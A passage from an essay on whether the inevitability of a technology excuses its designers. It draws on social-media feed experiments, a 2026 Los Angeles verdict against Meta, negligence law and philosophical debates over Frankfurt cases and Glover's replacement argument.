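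The experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, included 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign. After about a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt roughly two points warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt roughly two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of average change in the United States. The effect is small, and nobody knows whether it would last, but it came from moving a limited group of posts for a single week.

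A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out, which could explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Guess and colleagues. On Facebook, it showed users less abuse but more political content from untrustworthy sources. Comparing only "the algorithm" with "no algorithm" leaves out most of the available designs, including rankings that keep the feed useful and give less weight to hatred.

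Some of the experimental evidence also supports the defence. People whose Instagram feed became chronological spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so a company that was the only one to give up ranking would have good reason to fear losing users to its rivals. None of these experiments studied children or compulsive use, which were the main issues in the court cases.

### Echo chambers without engagement ranking

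The best evidence for the defence comes from a simulation. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal social network with 500 artificial users. Each user was a language model assigned its own political views, background and interests from American survey data. The users could post about the news, repost each other's posts and follow one another. The network did not predict what any of them would click on.

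The familiar problems appeared anyway. Users mostly followed people of their own party, a few users got nearly all the attention, and users with extreme views had more influence than moderate ones. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six reforms. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made the extreme users stand out more. Hiding follower counts had little effect. A "bridging" algorithm, which promotes posts that appeal across party lines, weakened the link between extreme views and attention but concentrated attention on fewer users. Larooij and Törnberg suggest the problems start with reposting itself. People repost what provokes them, their followers discover new accounts that way, and the network grows around the most provocative users.

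If real networks work like this, much of the polarisation would have come with any network of this kind, and the engineers who designed the ranking are less to blame for it than their critics think. But a simulation shows only that a certain set of rules and a certain kind of user are enough to produce the pattern. In real networks the pattern might have other causes, and ranking could still make it worse.

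The artificial users are a particular worry because language models learn from online text, including arguments on networks that ranked posts by engagement. They may be imitating habits that people picked up from ranked feeds, in which case the effects of ranking were still present in the simulation. The simulated network also favoured popular posts to some extent, because it showed each user some strangers' posts that had already been reposted many times.

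Researchers can reduce the first worry by comparing simulated users with real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), written partly by researchers at Meta, used 13,835 simulated users to test three ways of getting people to engage with verified news. Moving news higher in the feed worked better than adding more of it or having celebrities recommend it. The researchers compared the effect of adding news with the result of an experiment on people, and both were in the same direction. They did not check the larger effect, that of moving news higher. For now, simulations like this are an inexpensive way to decide what to test on people.

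Even if Larooij and Törnberg are right, reposting is a feature too. Twitter's users invented it by copying a post and typing "RT" in front of it, and Twitter made it a button in 2009. Chris Wetherell, who led the team that built the button, later regretted how easy it made sharing in anger. Twitter could hardly have prevented reposting, since users were already doing it, but it could have made reposting take some effort.

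### Reasonable alternatives and the custom of an industry

Manufacturers have long told courts that there was no other way to build a product, and courts have a test for that claim. The American Law Institute, an influential body of lawyers, published one version in 1998. Under it, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The injured person usually has to describe the alternative and show that it was practical. Plaintiffs have an easier case in California. Since a 1978 case about a forklift-like loader, a plaintiff there can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

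Under this test, the efficiency claim succeeds if every safer design would have been useless or ruinously expensive. But the manufacturer has to compare designs, and showing that its own works isn't enough. For a social network, the obvious alternatives are autoplay that is off by default, a button for loading more posts, or no notifications at night. Instagram's old chronological feed is another, despite its drawbacks.

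Companies often add that everyone in the industry does the same. The classic answer is Judge Learned Hand's 1932 ruling in the case of the *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard the storm forecast on the radio and taken shelter. The *Hooper* and its companion had no working receivers, and few tug owners at the time supplied them. Hand still ruled against the tugs' owner. He wrote that usual practice is good evidence of what is prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts have the last word on what care requires.

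In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand put the idea of reasonable care into algebra. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss, leaving the precaution out is negligent when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose that a network has a million teenage users, that notifications at night give one in 10,000 of them a serious problem each year, and that each case does $50,000 worth of harm. (These numbers are made up.) The expected loss is $5 million a year. If turning the notifications off costs the company $2 million, under the formula it should turn them off, even if every rival leaves them on. If turning them off costs $8 million, the company doesn't have to. People can still dispute whether lost advertising belongs in *B*, the cost of the precaution, and how much a teenager's sleep is worth, but in court, unlike in a product meeting, the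 company doesn't have the final say on those numbers.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A jury in Los Angeles applied the duty of reasonable care to social networks in March 2026, in the first of thousands of similar lawsuits to reach trial there. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had been hooked on social media since childhood and that this had made her existing psychological problems worse. She sued Meta over Instagram and Google over YouTube. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled before trial.

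As the law firm Hollingsworth LLP explains, her lawyers attacked infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the algorithms that choose what to promote, rather than any particular post or video. They did so because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects websites from being sued over what their users post.

The jurors decided two claims against each company, one for negligent design or operation and one for failure to warn. They answered yes to all seven questions on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026). They found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They also found that Meta knew or should have known of the danger to minors and failed to warn of it, that a reasonable platform designer would have warned, and that the failure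 to warn was a substantial factor in the harm.

The jurors had to judge Meta against a reasonable designer, whatever its rivals did, which was closer to the *Hooper* principle than to strict liability. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for a defect however careful it was. Judge Carolyn Kuhl had thrown those claims out of the Los Angeles cases in 2023, so the jurors did not decide whether Instagram was a defective product under that rule. The verdict form therefore had no separate question about a reasonable alternative design, and the jurors did not have to say which feature Meta should have changed.

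The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The Daily Journal reports that the jury split 10–2 on negligence, then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026).

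The companies disputed almost everything. A Meta spokesperson said that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and Google said that YouTube is a streaming service, not a social network. In *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2026) thought the argument about causes was serious. K.G.M. had suffered a great deal of trauma unrelated to her phone, and there was some evidence that social media had helped her cope. But the jurors only had to find that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which it could be even if a difficult home life also contributed.

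Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that after the verdict Meta argued K.G.M. was addicted to other people's posts and videos, not to the platforms. On 9 June Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence for it and rejected the companies' defences under Section 230 and the First Amendment. She held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' own design choices, according to The American Bazaar (2026), and the court had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content. Meta filed its notice of appeal in early July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports, and YouTube followed six days later.

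No second jury in Los Angeles has tested the theory. Two more teenagers' claims were due to be tried together that autumn, but YouTube and TikTok settled with both teenagers, and Meta followed by the end of October. Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026).

The largest settlement came in August, when Meta ended a separate trial by agreeing with nearly all the states to pay up to about $17 billion and change its apps for teenagers. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) lists a default two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, hidden like counts, and an optional feed that isn't personalised, but the apps will keep infinite scroll.

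Under that settlement, Meta will tighten its limits on daily use and night-time access if TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent rules (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). About $5 billion of the payment also depends on these rivals. Meta evidently fears that teenagers would go elsewhere if it acted alone, and the experiment with Instagram's feed suggests that this fear has some basis. But a company can do something about the problem, for example by asking for rules that bind everybody. If a manager says that competition left no choice, critics can therefore reply that the company could have supported such rules years earlier.

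### Whether design can be separated from content

The day after the verdict, Mike Masnick, a critic of Meta, attacked its reasoning in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would get addicted, and nobody would sue. He concludes that the features do harm only through the content they deliver, so a lawsuit over "design" is really a lawsuit over content. Goldman likewise calls the line between design and content "illusory", because a social network's service consists of its users' posts, and arranging those posts is a publisher's decision. Clay Calvert, in *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (2026), objects to the idea that the material K.G.M. watched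 was not what harmed her.

The paint example shows that the features aren't enough to cause harm on their own, but not that they make no difference. A steep staircase without a handrail injures nobody in an empty building, but if someone falls down it, the architect still can't blame them. To find out what a feature contributes, you have to change it while keeping the content the same. Guess and colleagues came close to this when they reordered the posts shown to Facebook users who kept the same friends and followed the same pages. The reordering cut the time participants spent on Facebook by a fifth.

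Masnick's objection is stronger against some features than others. A company can switch off autoplay or stop sending notifications at night without removing any posts. Ranking, however, has to take some account of what is in the posts. Piccardi and colleagues lowered hostility by picking out posts that expressed particular political attitudes, and a court that ordered a company to do the same would be telling it which opinions to promote.

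He also worries about who will face such claims next. Every forum has to put its posts in some order, even if only newest first, so lawyers could call almost anything a design choice. A jury would probably expect less of a hobbyist's forum than of Meta, since reasonable care depends on the risk and on what precautions cost. But small sites can't afford to defend even a lawsuit they would win, and Section 230 often lets them end one early. That is a good reason to be careful about weakening the law, but it doesn't help show that Meta's designers had no choice.

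The companies' best legal defence conflicts with the efficiency claim. To get the protection that publishers enjoy, they need to argue that arranging a feed is an editorial decision, like choosing what goes on a front page. If they argue this, they can hardly also claim that the technology determined how the feed was arranged.

### Legal liability and moral blame

If the appeal court accepts the Section 230 argument, K.G.M. will lose her $6 million, but the ruling won't clear Meta of blame for how it designed Instagram. It will mean that Congress barred such lawsuits, for reasons separate from whether Meta was at fault. Settlements tell us even less about blame. Meta may have paid the states because it expected to lose, or because a long trial would have been bad for business.

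Negligence also differs from blame in how far it depends on a person's ability to understand a danger. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned. His lawyer argued that he had used his best judgement and should not suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The court held him to the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take. That is a sensible rule for deciding who should pay for the cottages, but someone who really could not have understood the danger might still deserve little blame.

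The jury's finding on punitive damages comes closer to assigning blame. It required clear and convincing evidence that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* records that the jurors found it. Under California law, malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the jurors judged the evidence correctly, somebody at each company knew of the danger and carried on, so that person can't use ignorance as an excuse.

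The verdict doesn't assign responsibility to any individual, because the defendants were companies and the verdict forms had no space for dividing a company's responsibility among the people who worked there. The 70% of responsibility assigned to Meta covers the executives who approved Instagram's features, the engineers who built them on instructions, and any employees who argued against them and lost.

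## Whether people can be responsible for what they could not prevent

Suppose the technology was inevitable and its designers could not have stopped it by refusing to work on it. Then steps 1 and 2 of the numbered argument are true, and the defence depends on step 3, the principle that nobody is to blame for what they could not have prevented.

People appeal to something like step 3 whenever they say "I had no choice" or "It was unavoidable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) suggests that such pleas rest on the principle that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. Designers can seldom use this principle, because it concerns acts rather than outcomes. An engineer who wrote a ranking system could usually have taken another job, but could not have prevented ranked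 feeds from existing. The defence therefore needs a principle about responsibility for outcomes, a topic philosophers reached through an argument about acts.

### Frankfurt's counterexample

Hardly any philosophers doubted the principle of alternative possibilities until Frankfurt attacked it in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not intervene unless he has to, so he waits to see what Jones decides. If Jones is about to decide against it, Black will force him to do it, perhaps with a threat, a potion or direct interference with his brain. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

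Jones could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt thinks he is just as responsible as he would have been without Black. Philosophers call examples like this Frankfurt cases. They are cases of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome and a backup would have produced it if the first had failed.

Frankfurt's explanation is that whatever makes an act unavoidable is usually also the reason the person does it, but it need not be. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, adapts an example from earlier writers in which someone secretly puts a drug in a driver's coffee, slowing her reactions so much that she can't avoid a pedestrian. We excuse her, but in this case the drug both caused the collision and made it unavoidable. If the drug had made the collision unavoidable without causing it, and she had hit the pedestrian out of malice, few people would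 accept the drug as an excuse.

Frankfurt thought that when we accept "I couldn't have done otherwise" as an excuse, we assume it explains why the person acted. He called it disingenuous for people to offer this excuse when they know they acted for quite different reasons. He therefore proposed the narrower principle that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it "only because" they could not have done otherwise.

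### Van Inwagen's principle about outcomes

Peter van Inwagen responded with the principle that people are morally responsible for a fact only if they were once able to prevent it. Fischer (1998), in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, calls this the principle of possible prevention. It is very close to step 3, and it is the strongest philosophical support for the argument from inevitability.

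Michon (2017), in *La responsabilité pour ce qui est inévitable*, retells one of van Inwagen's examples. A rider on a runaway horse can steer it but can't stop it. At a fork he takes the road to Rome, hoping that the horse will do some damage there. He doesn't know that the other road also leads to Rome. Van Inwagen holds that the rider is not responsible for the fact that a horse damaged Rome, since that would have happened whichever road he took. He says the same about an assassin who kills a president when a second gunman would otherwise have done it. Van Inwagen thinks that if the assassin still seems responsible, it is because we have in mind the particular death caused by his bullet, which he could have prevented.

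The principle therefore excuses designers less than they might hope. Perhaps Instagram's designers could not have prevented photo-sharing networks from existing, but they could have prevented Instagram from having the feed it had in 2016. They could also have prevented any harm to particular people that a different design would have avoided. Even a designer who only made a technology arrive three months sooner could have prevented people from having it during those months.

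The principle also requires that the designer was unable to prevent the outcome, but in step 1 the outcome is only nearly certain. If ten independent rivals each have a 30% chance of success, a refusal has about a 3% chance of leaving the technology unbuilt, which is hardly an ability to prevent it. With two such rivals, the chance is 49%. Storrs-Fox points out that people can be able to do things they often fail at, such as hitting the bullseye at darts, so a designer with only two rivals could not claim to have been unable to prevent the outcome.

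Even so, clearing designers of responsibility for the general outcome would matter a lot. Van Inwagen (2025) argues in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that we mostly blame people for outcomes. If Henry promises to feed your cat while you are away but doesn't, and the cat dies, you are much more likely to blame him for the cat's death than for not feeding it. Critics of social networks likewise complain mainly about the networks' effects on people.

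In the same essay, van Inwagen argues that blame depends on ability. A state of affairs is somebody's fault only if there is something they should have done and didn't, and it makes no sense to tell people they should do what they can't. Suppose a neurosurgeon stood ready to change Henry's mind if Henry decided to stay home with the cat. Then "You should stay and feed the cat" would be the wrong advice, and van Inwagen concludes that the cat's death would not be Henry's fault.

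This argument doesn't help most designers, because it excuses only people who couldn't have acted differently, and designers usually could have. "You should leave autoplay off" is sensible advice to a company that can change the setting in an afternoon, whatever its rivals are doing. To get an excuse from van Inwagen, designers have to rely on the more demanding principle of possible prevention, under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it by acting differently.

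Designers may be responsible even if they could not have acted differently at the last moment. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver whose dispatcher sends him to 778 Dowling Street. He goes to 78 Downing Street instead, and the patient dies. The driver had taken so much methamphetamine that he could not have remembered the address. But he took the drug voluntarily, knowing what it did to him, so he is still responsible for going to the wrong place. A company that can't rebuild its feed a week before launch may be in a similar position if it ignored warnings a year earlier.

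### "Assassin" and "Missile"

In *The Inevitable*, Fischer and Ravizza (1992) compare two cases to argue that van Inwagen's principle sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes the wrong one.

In "Assassin", Sam plans to murder the mayor of his town, mainly because he hates the mayor's progressive taxes. He tells his friend Jack, who likes the plan but worries that Sam might lose his nerve. Jack secretly puts a device in Sam's brain that will make him go through with the murder if he shows any sign of wavering. Sam never wavers. He shoots the mayor for his own reasons, and the device only monitors him.

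In "Missile", Joan knows that Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan has a weapon that can deflect it to a less populous part of the city, but she can't stop it from hitting the city somewhere. She deflects it.

Sam could not have prevented the mayor's death, and Joan could not have prevented the bombing of Washington. Yet Fischer and Ravizza hold that Sam is responsible for the death, while Joan is responsible only for where the missile lands. If they are right, Joan's inability to prevent the bombing can't be what excuses her from responsibility for it, because Sam was equally unable to prevent the death.

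They explain the difference by what they call a responsive sequence, which runs from the person's decision to the outcome. In plain steps, their test is:

1. Look at how the person actually decided. Could someone deciding in that way have acted differently if given a good enough reason?
2. Imagine that the person does act differently. Set aside every backup cause that never operated, but keep the things that really happened.
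3. Ask whether the outcome still occurs. If it doesn't, the sequence is responsive, and the person can be responsible for the outcome.

Sam thought about what he was doing, and some reason, such as a sudden tax cut, could have changed his mind. Under the test, we ignore Jack's device because it never operated. Without the device, the mayor would have lived if Sam had not fired, so Sam is responsible for the death.

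Joan's decision also responds to reasons, but the missile was actually in the air when she made it. The missile therefore stays in the test, unlike an unused backup, and Washington gets hit whatever she does. But which district it hits depends on her, so she is responsible for that.

Fischer also offers an explanation of why van Inwagen's principle is tempting. Sam is responsible for the fact that the mayor died, but not for the fact that the mayor was going to die one way or another, which is due to Jack's device. People who don't separate the two facts may excuse Sam for both. The argument from inevitability can lead to the same mistake. A designer is not responsible for the fact that somebody was going to build the technology, but may still be responsible for the fact that it exists.

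(Fischer's other main argument is that if two assassins fire at once, van Inwagen's principle leaves nobody responsible for the death.)

### Whether a designer is like Sam or like Joan

The answer depends on what had already happened when the designer acted. Suppose a company launches a new and harmful kind of feed, and three rivals that would have launched it within a year drop their plans because the company launched first. The test excludes those plans, as it excludes Jack's device. With the plans excluded, the feed would not exist without the company, so the company is responsible for its existence even though the rivals were eager to launch it too.

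A designer who arrives when a technology is already in use is more like Joan. Friendster and MySpace were running before Zuckerberg launched Facebook, so he isn't responsible for the existence of online social networks. The engineer who joined a numerical control project in 1956 is in a similar position, because the Air Force had placed its orders the year before.

The same person can be like Joan with respect to one outcome and like Sam with respect to another. Zuckerberg is like Joan with respect to the existence of social networking, which he did not start. He is like Sam with respect to Facebook's decision to give a long comment thirty times the weight of a like, because that outcome was not already under way. If other companies would have chosen similar weights, they were only backups to Facebook.

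On either comparison, designers are responsible for the form of the technology to the extent that they could choose it. A designer like Sam is responsible for both the technology and its form. A designer like Joan is still responsible for the form, just as Joan is responsible for where the missile lands. Most people would praise Joan for sending it to a less populous district. If she had sent it to a crowded one because she owned property in the other, she could not have defended herself by saying that Washington was going to be bombed anyway.

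Facebook had that sort of choice over the angry face, which it kept giving extra weight for months after its own data scientists had linked the reaction to misinformation and abuse. Even if social networks were inevitable, that would not excuse the delay.

Joan had a weapon that could change the missile's course, so the comparison with her applies only to people who could have changed a product's design. An engineer who only carried out instructions may have had no such influence, and would then be more like someone who watched the missile come down. If the efficiency claim were true of a product and only one design could work, its designers could not have chosen a different one. They would still be responsible for the product's existence if, like Sam, they had started it.

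### Critics of Frankfurt cases

Storrs-Fox reports that after more than fifty years, philosophers still disagree about whether Frankfurt cases refute the principle of alternative possibilities. The lecture notes *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explain a common objection, that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom". Black needs an early sign that Jones is about to decide the wrong way, and Jones could have given it. Frankfurt's defenders reply that the ability to blush or hesitate is too slight to make anyone responsible for anything.

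Michon prefers an objection that presents Frankfurt with a dilemma. If the sign infallibly shows what Jones will decide, the example seems to assume determinism, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign is fallible, Jones might still decide otherwise after giving it, so he has an alternative. Some philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism also reject Frankfurt's reasoning. One of them writes in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that anyone persuaded by that reasoning has been "taken in by a bad argument".

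These objections matter a great deal for free will but much less for designers. They concern whether Black could make Jones's decision unavoidable. A rival company doesn't have to control a designer's decision, because it can wait and build the product if the designer doesn't. The designer was therefore free to refuse, even though the outcome was unavoidable.

Neil Levy disputes another assumption, that a backup which never acts makes no difference to a person's responsibility. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, describe his example of Jillian, who sees a child drowning but decides not to help. She is a good swimmer, but her phobia of deep water is so strong that without help she would have panicked. Unknown to her, a neurosurgeon was ready to calm her if she tried. It seems that she could have saved the child, and is responsible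 for not doing so, only because the neurosurgeon was there, even though he did nothing. Levy argues that if an idle backup can create responsibility, perhaps it can also remove it.

Cova and Naar reply that the two sets of intuitions don't conflict. Frankfurt's defenders already accept that a backup can take away an ability, since Black takes away Jones's ability to do otherwise. But responsibility always requires some abilities, like the ability to respond to reasons, while others, like the ability to rescue a swimmer, matter only in certain situations. This seems a good answer in the case of designers. A competitor may take away their power to keep a product off the market, but they are still as able as before to think about whether to build it.

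Michon's own criticism is the most relevant because it concerns outcomes. It builds on an example from the philosopher William Rowe, in which you throw a switch that sends a train down a track where it kills a dog. If the other track, unknown to you, curves back to the same spot, Fischer and Ravizza would say you are not responsible for the dog's death. If the other track leads safely away, but a villain would have thrown the switch if you hadn't, they would say you are responsible.

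Michon then adds workers who are about to join the two tracks. If they finish just before you throw the switch, the dog was already doomed and you are not responsible for its death. If they would have finished just afterwards, still in time to bring the train back, their work doesn't count under the test and you are responsible. Michon doesn't believe a few seconds can make such a difference. The test has a similar result for designers, since a rival's product may count as a missile in the air if it came out on Monday but only as an idle backup if it was due on Wednesday.

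This weakness in the test makes it harder to be confident about who is responsible for a technology's existence, but it does little to excuse designers for a form they could have changed. Michon defends the view that people are responsible for an outcome of their acts only if it would not have happened otherwise. A feed's particular ranking often meets that condition.

### People who failed to stop it

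The test works less well for people who did nothing. Michon discusses a case in which you see a child drowning and selfishly stay on the beach, unaware that sharks would have stopped you from reaching the child. You are to blame for not trying, but hardly for the fact that nobody saved the child. In a variant, the sharks are in a cage that a villain would have opened if you had dived in. Because the villain never acts, he doesn't count under the test, and you become responsible for the failed rescue.

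Fischer and Ravizza accept this result, but most philosophers who discuss such cases do not, including several who otherwise side with Frankfurt. *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* presents the challenge to these dissenters as an argument that the two kinds of shark do not differ in principle. Carolina Sartorio, one of the dissenters, holds that an act or omission causes an outcome only if it makes a difference to how the outcome comes about. Sam's shot does, because without it the device would have caused the death, but staying on the beach doesn't, because diving in would not have saved the child.

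If that is right, an employee who kept quiet about a harmful feature has a better excuse than the people who built it. If managers would have overruled any objection, the employee is to blame for not speaking up but not for the feature's release.

Michon thinks that acts and omissions deserve the same treatment, because some outcomes result from both. In an example he takes from the philosopher Alison McIntyre, a princess delays an opera by standing for the photographers, unaware that a magnetic field would have stopped her from sitting down. Her standing and her not sitting equally cause the delay, so it would be odd to hold her responsible for it under one description but not the other. A company that leaves infinite scroll running is also both doing something and failing to stop it, but unlike the princess, it can stop at any time.

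### Designers who knew about the backup

In "Assassin", Sam does not know that the device exists. Designers usually know about their rivals and often mention them in their own defence, so comparing them to Sam may be unfair.

Fischer and Ravizza allow for one such case. On their account, people are not responsible for an outcome if they bring it about solely because they believe they can't prevent it. Levy (2002) goes further in *Excusing responsibility for the inevitable*, a critique of their account. He agrees that inevitability does not normally excuse anyone when the backup never acts. But he argues that someone who knows about the backup and what it would do might have an excuse, even though she acts of her own free will.

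A belief that one cannot prevent something may be an excuse even if it is false. Storrs-Fox imagines a bad runner who lets a thief escape because he is sure he could never catch her. Someone has secretly given him a drug that makes him fast enough to do so. He had good reason to think he couldn't catch her, so it seems unfair to hold him responsible. By the same reasoning, a designer who had strong evidence that a technology was inevitable might have an excuse even if historians later found that it wasn't.

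This is the best case for an excuse, and whether it succeeds depends on why the designer acted. An earlier version of Frankfurt's example suggests that knowing about the backup isn't enough to excuse someone. Jones decides to do something, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. He knows the threat would have made him give in, but he acts only for his original reasons. Frankfurt holds this Jones fully responsible, but would excuse a different Jones who panics at the threat, forgets his earlier decision and acts from fear alone.

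Designers will find it hard to show that they acted only because they could not prevent the outcome. A threat gives people a reason to obey, but the belief that a technology is coming anyway gives nobody a reason to build it, since it would be expected to arrive without their help. Designers need some further motive, such as money, prestige, curiosity or the hope of making the product safer than a rival would. That hope is closer to a justification than an excuse.

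At the end of his paper, Frankfurt considers someone who does a thing partly because it was unavoidable but also because they really wanted to do it. He says such a person "may well be morally responsible". Neither his principle nor Fischer and Ravizza's therefore exempts a designer who also acts for profit or prestige. Fischer and Ravizza's requires that the belief that the act was unavoidable be the person's only reason for acting.

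It helps to ask whether the designer would have gone ahead even if refusing would have stopped the technology. The founders of Mechanize presumably would have, since they believe that automation will bring abundance and want it to come sooner. Zuckerberg launched Facebook even though, as he recalled, he expected a big technology company to connect the world. That expectation, if anything, gave him a reason to leave the work to such a company.

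The hardest case is a designer who would have refused if that could have stopped the technology, but who took a well-paid job building it because it was coming anyway. The money was a reason to take the job, and the belief in inevitability removed a reason against it. The designer did not act solely on that belief, so the exemption doesn't apply. But someone who would have given up the salary to prevent the harm seems less blameworthy than someone who would have taken it regardless. If excuses come in degrees, as Austin and Erin Kelly hold, this designer has a partial excuse.

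The excuse of inevitability covers only what the designer had good reason to think inevitable, usually the technology's existence. Zuckerberg hesitated to apply the reshare fix more widely because, his colleague reported, it might lower the company's engagement score. The decision was his, so he could not claim to have kept the old ranking solely because it was unavoidable.

The exemption applies more easily to people who kept quiet than to people who built something. An engineer who believes a feature will ship whatever anyone says has a complete reason not to object, because objecting would be pointless. Like the bad runner, the engineer may have an excuse even if the belief is false. But an engineer who also kept quiet to protect a promotion had another motive and, like a designer who built something for the money, can't claim the exemption.

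## The argument that someone else would have built it

A designer who says "If I don't build it, someone else will" may be trying to justify building the technology, not just excuse it. As a justification, the replacement argument is that building it was not wrong, because refusing would have changed nothing and so building it did no harm. Designers can argue this even if they acted for money or prestige, since the argument is about the effects of their actions, not their motives.

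### Glover's weapons scientist

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he turns it down. Glover points out that if this defence works, it works for almost any evil, since there will always be another applicant to run a gas chamber or torture prisoners for the police. Most people would not accept the defence from a torturer, but consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, have trouble explaining why it fails.

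Glover first responds to people who say that their act makes only a small difference. Often they are wrongly comparing it with the size of the whole problem. A donation that saves one person's life matters as much during a famine as at any other time, even though many others are still starving.

Some people who make this argument confuse two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because once a candidate has enough votes to win, further votes change nothing. Some harms instead build up gradually, in steps too small for anyone to notice. If you leave a heater on during a power shortage, the whole community might lose electricity for an extra hundredth of a second. Glover calls the point at which people start to notice a discrimination threshold, and he argues that contributions below it still count.

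In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch, a plate of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say that he harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

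Much of the work on a social network takes a very small amount from each of many people. Suppose an engineer's change to autoplay keeps each of 100 million users watching for two more seconds a day. No user would notice, but together they would lose more than 55,000 hours a day.

This doesn't answer the weapons scientist, though, because he is saying that the weapons would be the same without him, not that his contribution is small. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask "What if everyone did that?" either. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that we have to describe the act fully before we ask. Described fully, the act is taking such a job when an equally qualified biologist would otherwise take it. If every qualified biologist did that, nothing would change.

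### What a refusal can still change

Glover's own reply is that refusing usually has effects, even when a replacement is certain. The scientist could look for more useful research, which the other applicants might not bother to do. A refusal on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among his colleagues, and it leaves him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works as slowly as he can without getting fired, he will have to lie all the time, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

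One person's refusal can also encourage others to refuse. Glover calls this kind of effect a spiral and compares it to a run on a currency, in which each sale lowers confidence and leads to more sales. He admits that nobody can say in advance how many people it takes to start one.

Bernard Williams, who rejected consequentialism, was more sceptical about side effects than Glover was. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, he complained that people accept very weak evidence for such effects when they support the respectable answer. His doubt is reasonable for an unknown engineer, whose refusal may never become known outside the office. Glover agrees that it matters who refuses, and says a refusal by somebody like Bertrand Russell could have a large effect.

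In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, author of *Cybernetics*, a book on automatic control, wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union. Portside's *Why Trade Unions Should Fund Automation* (2018) quotes Wiener's account in the letter of a company's request for advice on automating jobs, which he "turned down unconditionally" because he did not want to be responsible for mass unemployment. But he expected others to suggest the same methods to industrialists before long, so he thought that refusing was "manifestly not enough" and offered his proposals to the union.

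Wiener could not prevent automation, but a union that knew it was coming could bargain over how it was used, as the metalworkers at Kongsberg later did. In another open letter, Wiener refused to supply his past work to people he feared would put it to military use, though he conceded that they could get it anyway with enough effort. He circulated the letter so that other scientists could think about what they would do in his place.

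Glover still thinks we should accept the replacement argument in some cases. If the weapons scientist is obscure, has a large family to feed and has almost no chance of finding other work, the side effects may favour taking the job. Glover adds, with some irony, that we should perhaps not publish this conclusion. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on his paper, explains the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour.

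### How much harm a refusal averts

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the details. Suppose a designer could build a technology that would do a total harm of *H*. If the designer refuses, there is a chance *q* that somebody else builds it *t* years later. The delay avoids *h* units of harm a year, but the replacement may build a worse version that does extra harm *W*. The expected harm after a refusal is *q*(*H* − *ht* + *W*). Subtracting this from *H* gives the harm that refusing averts:

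(1 − *q*)*H* + *q*(*ht*) − *qW*.

The value of a designer's refusal depends on the chance that nobody else builds the technology, the benefit of delaying it, and the harm of leaving the work to somebody worse.

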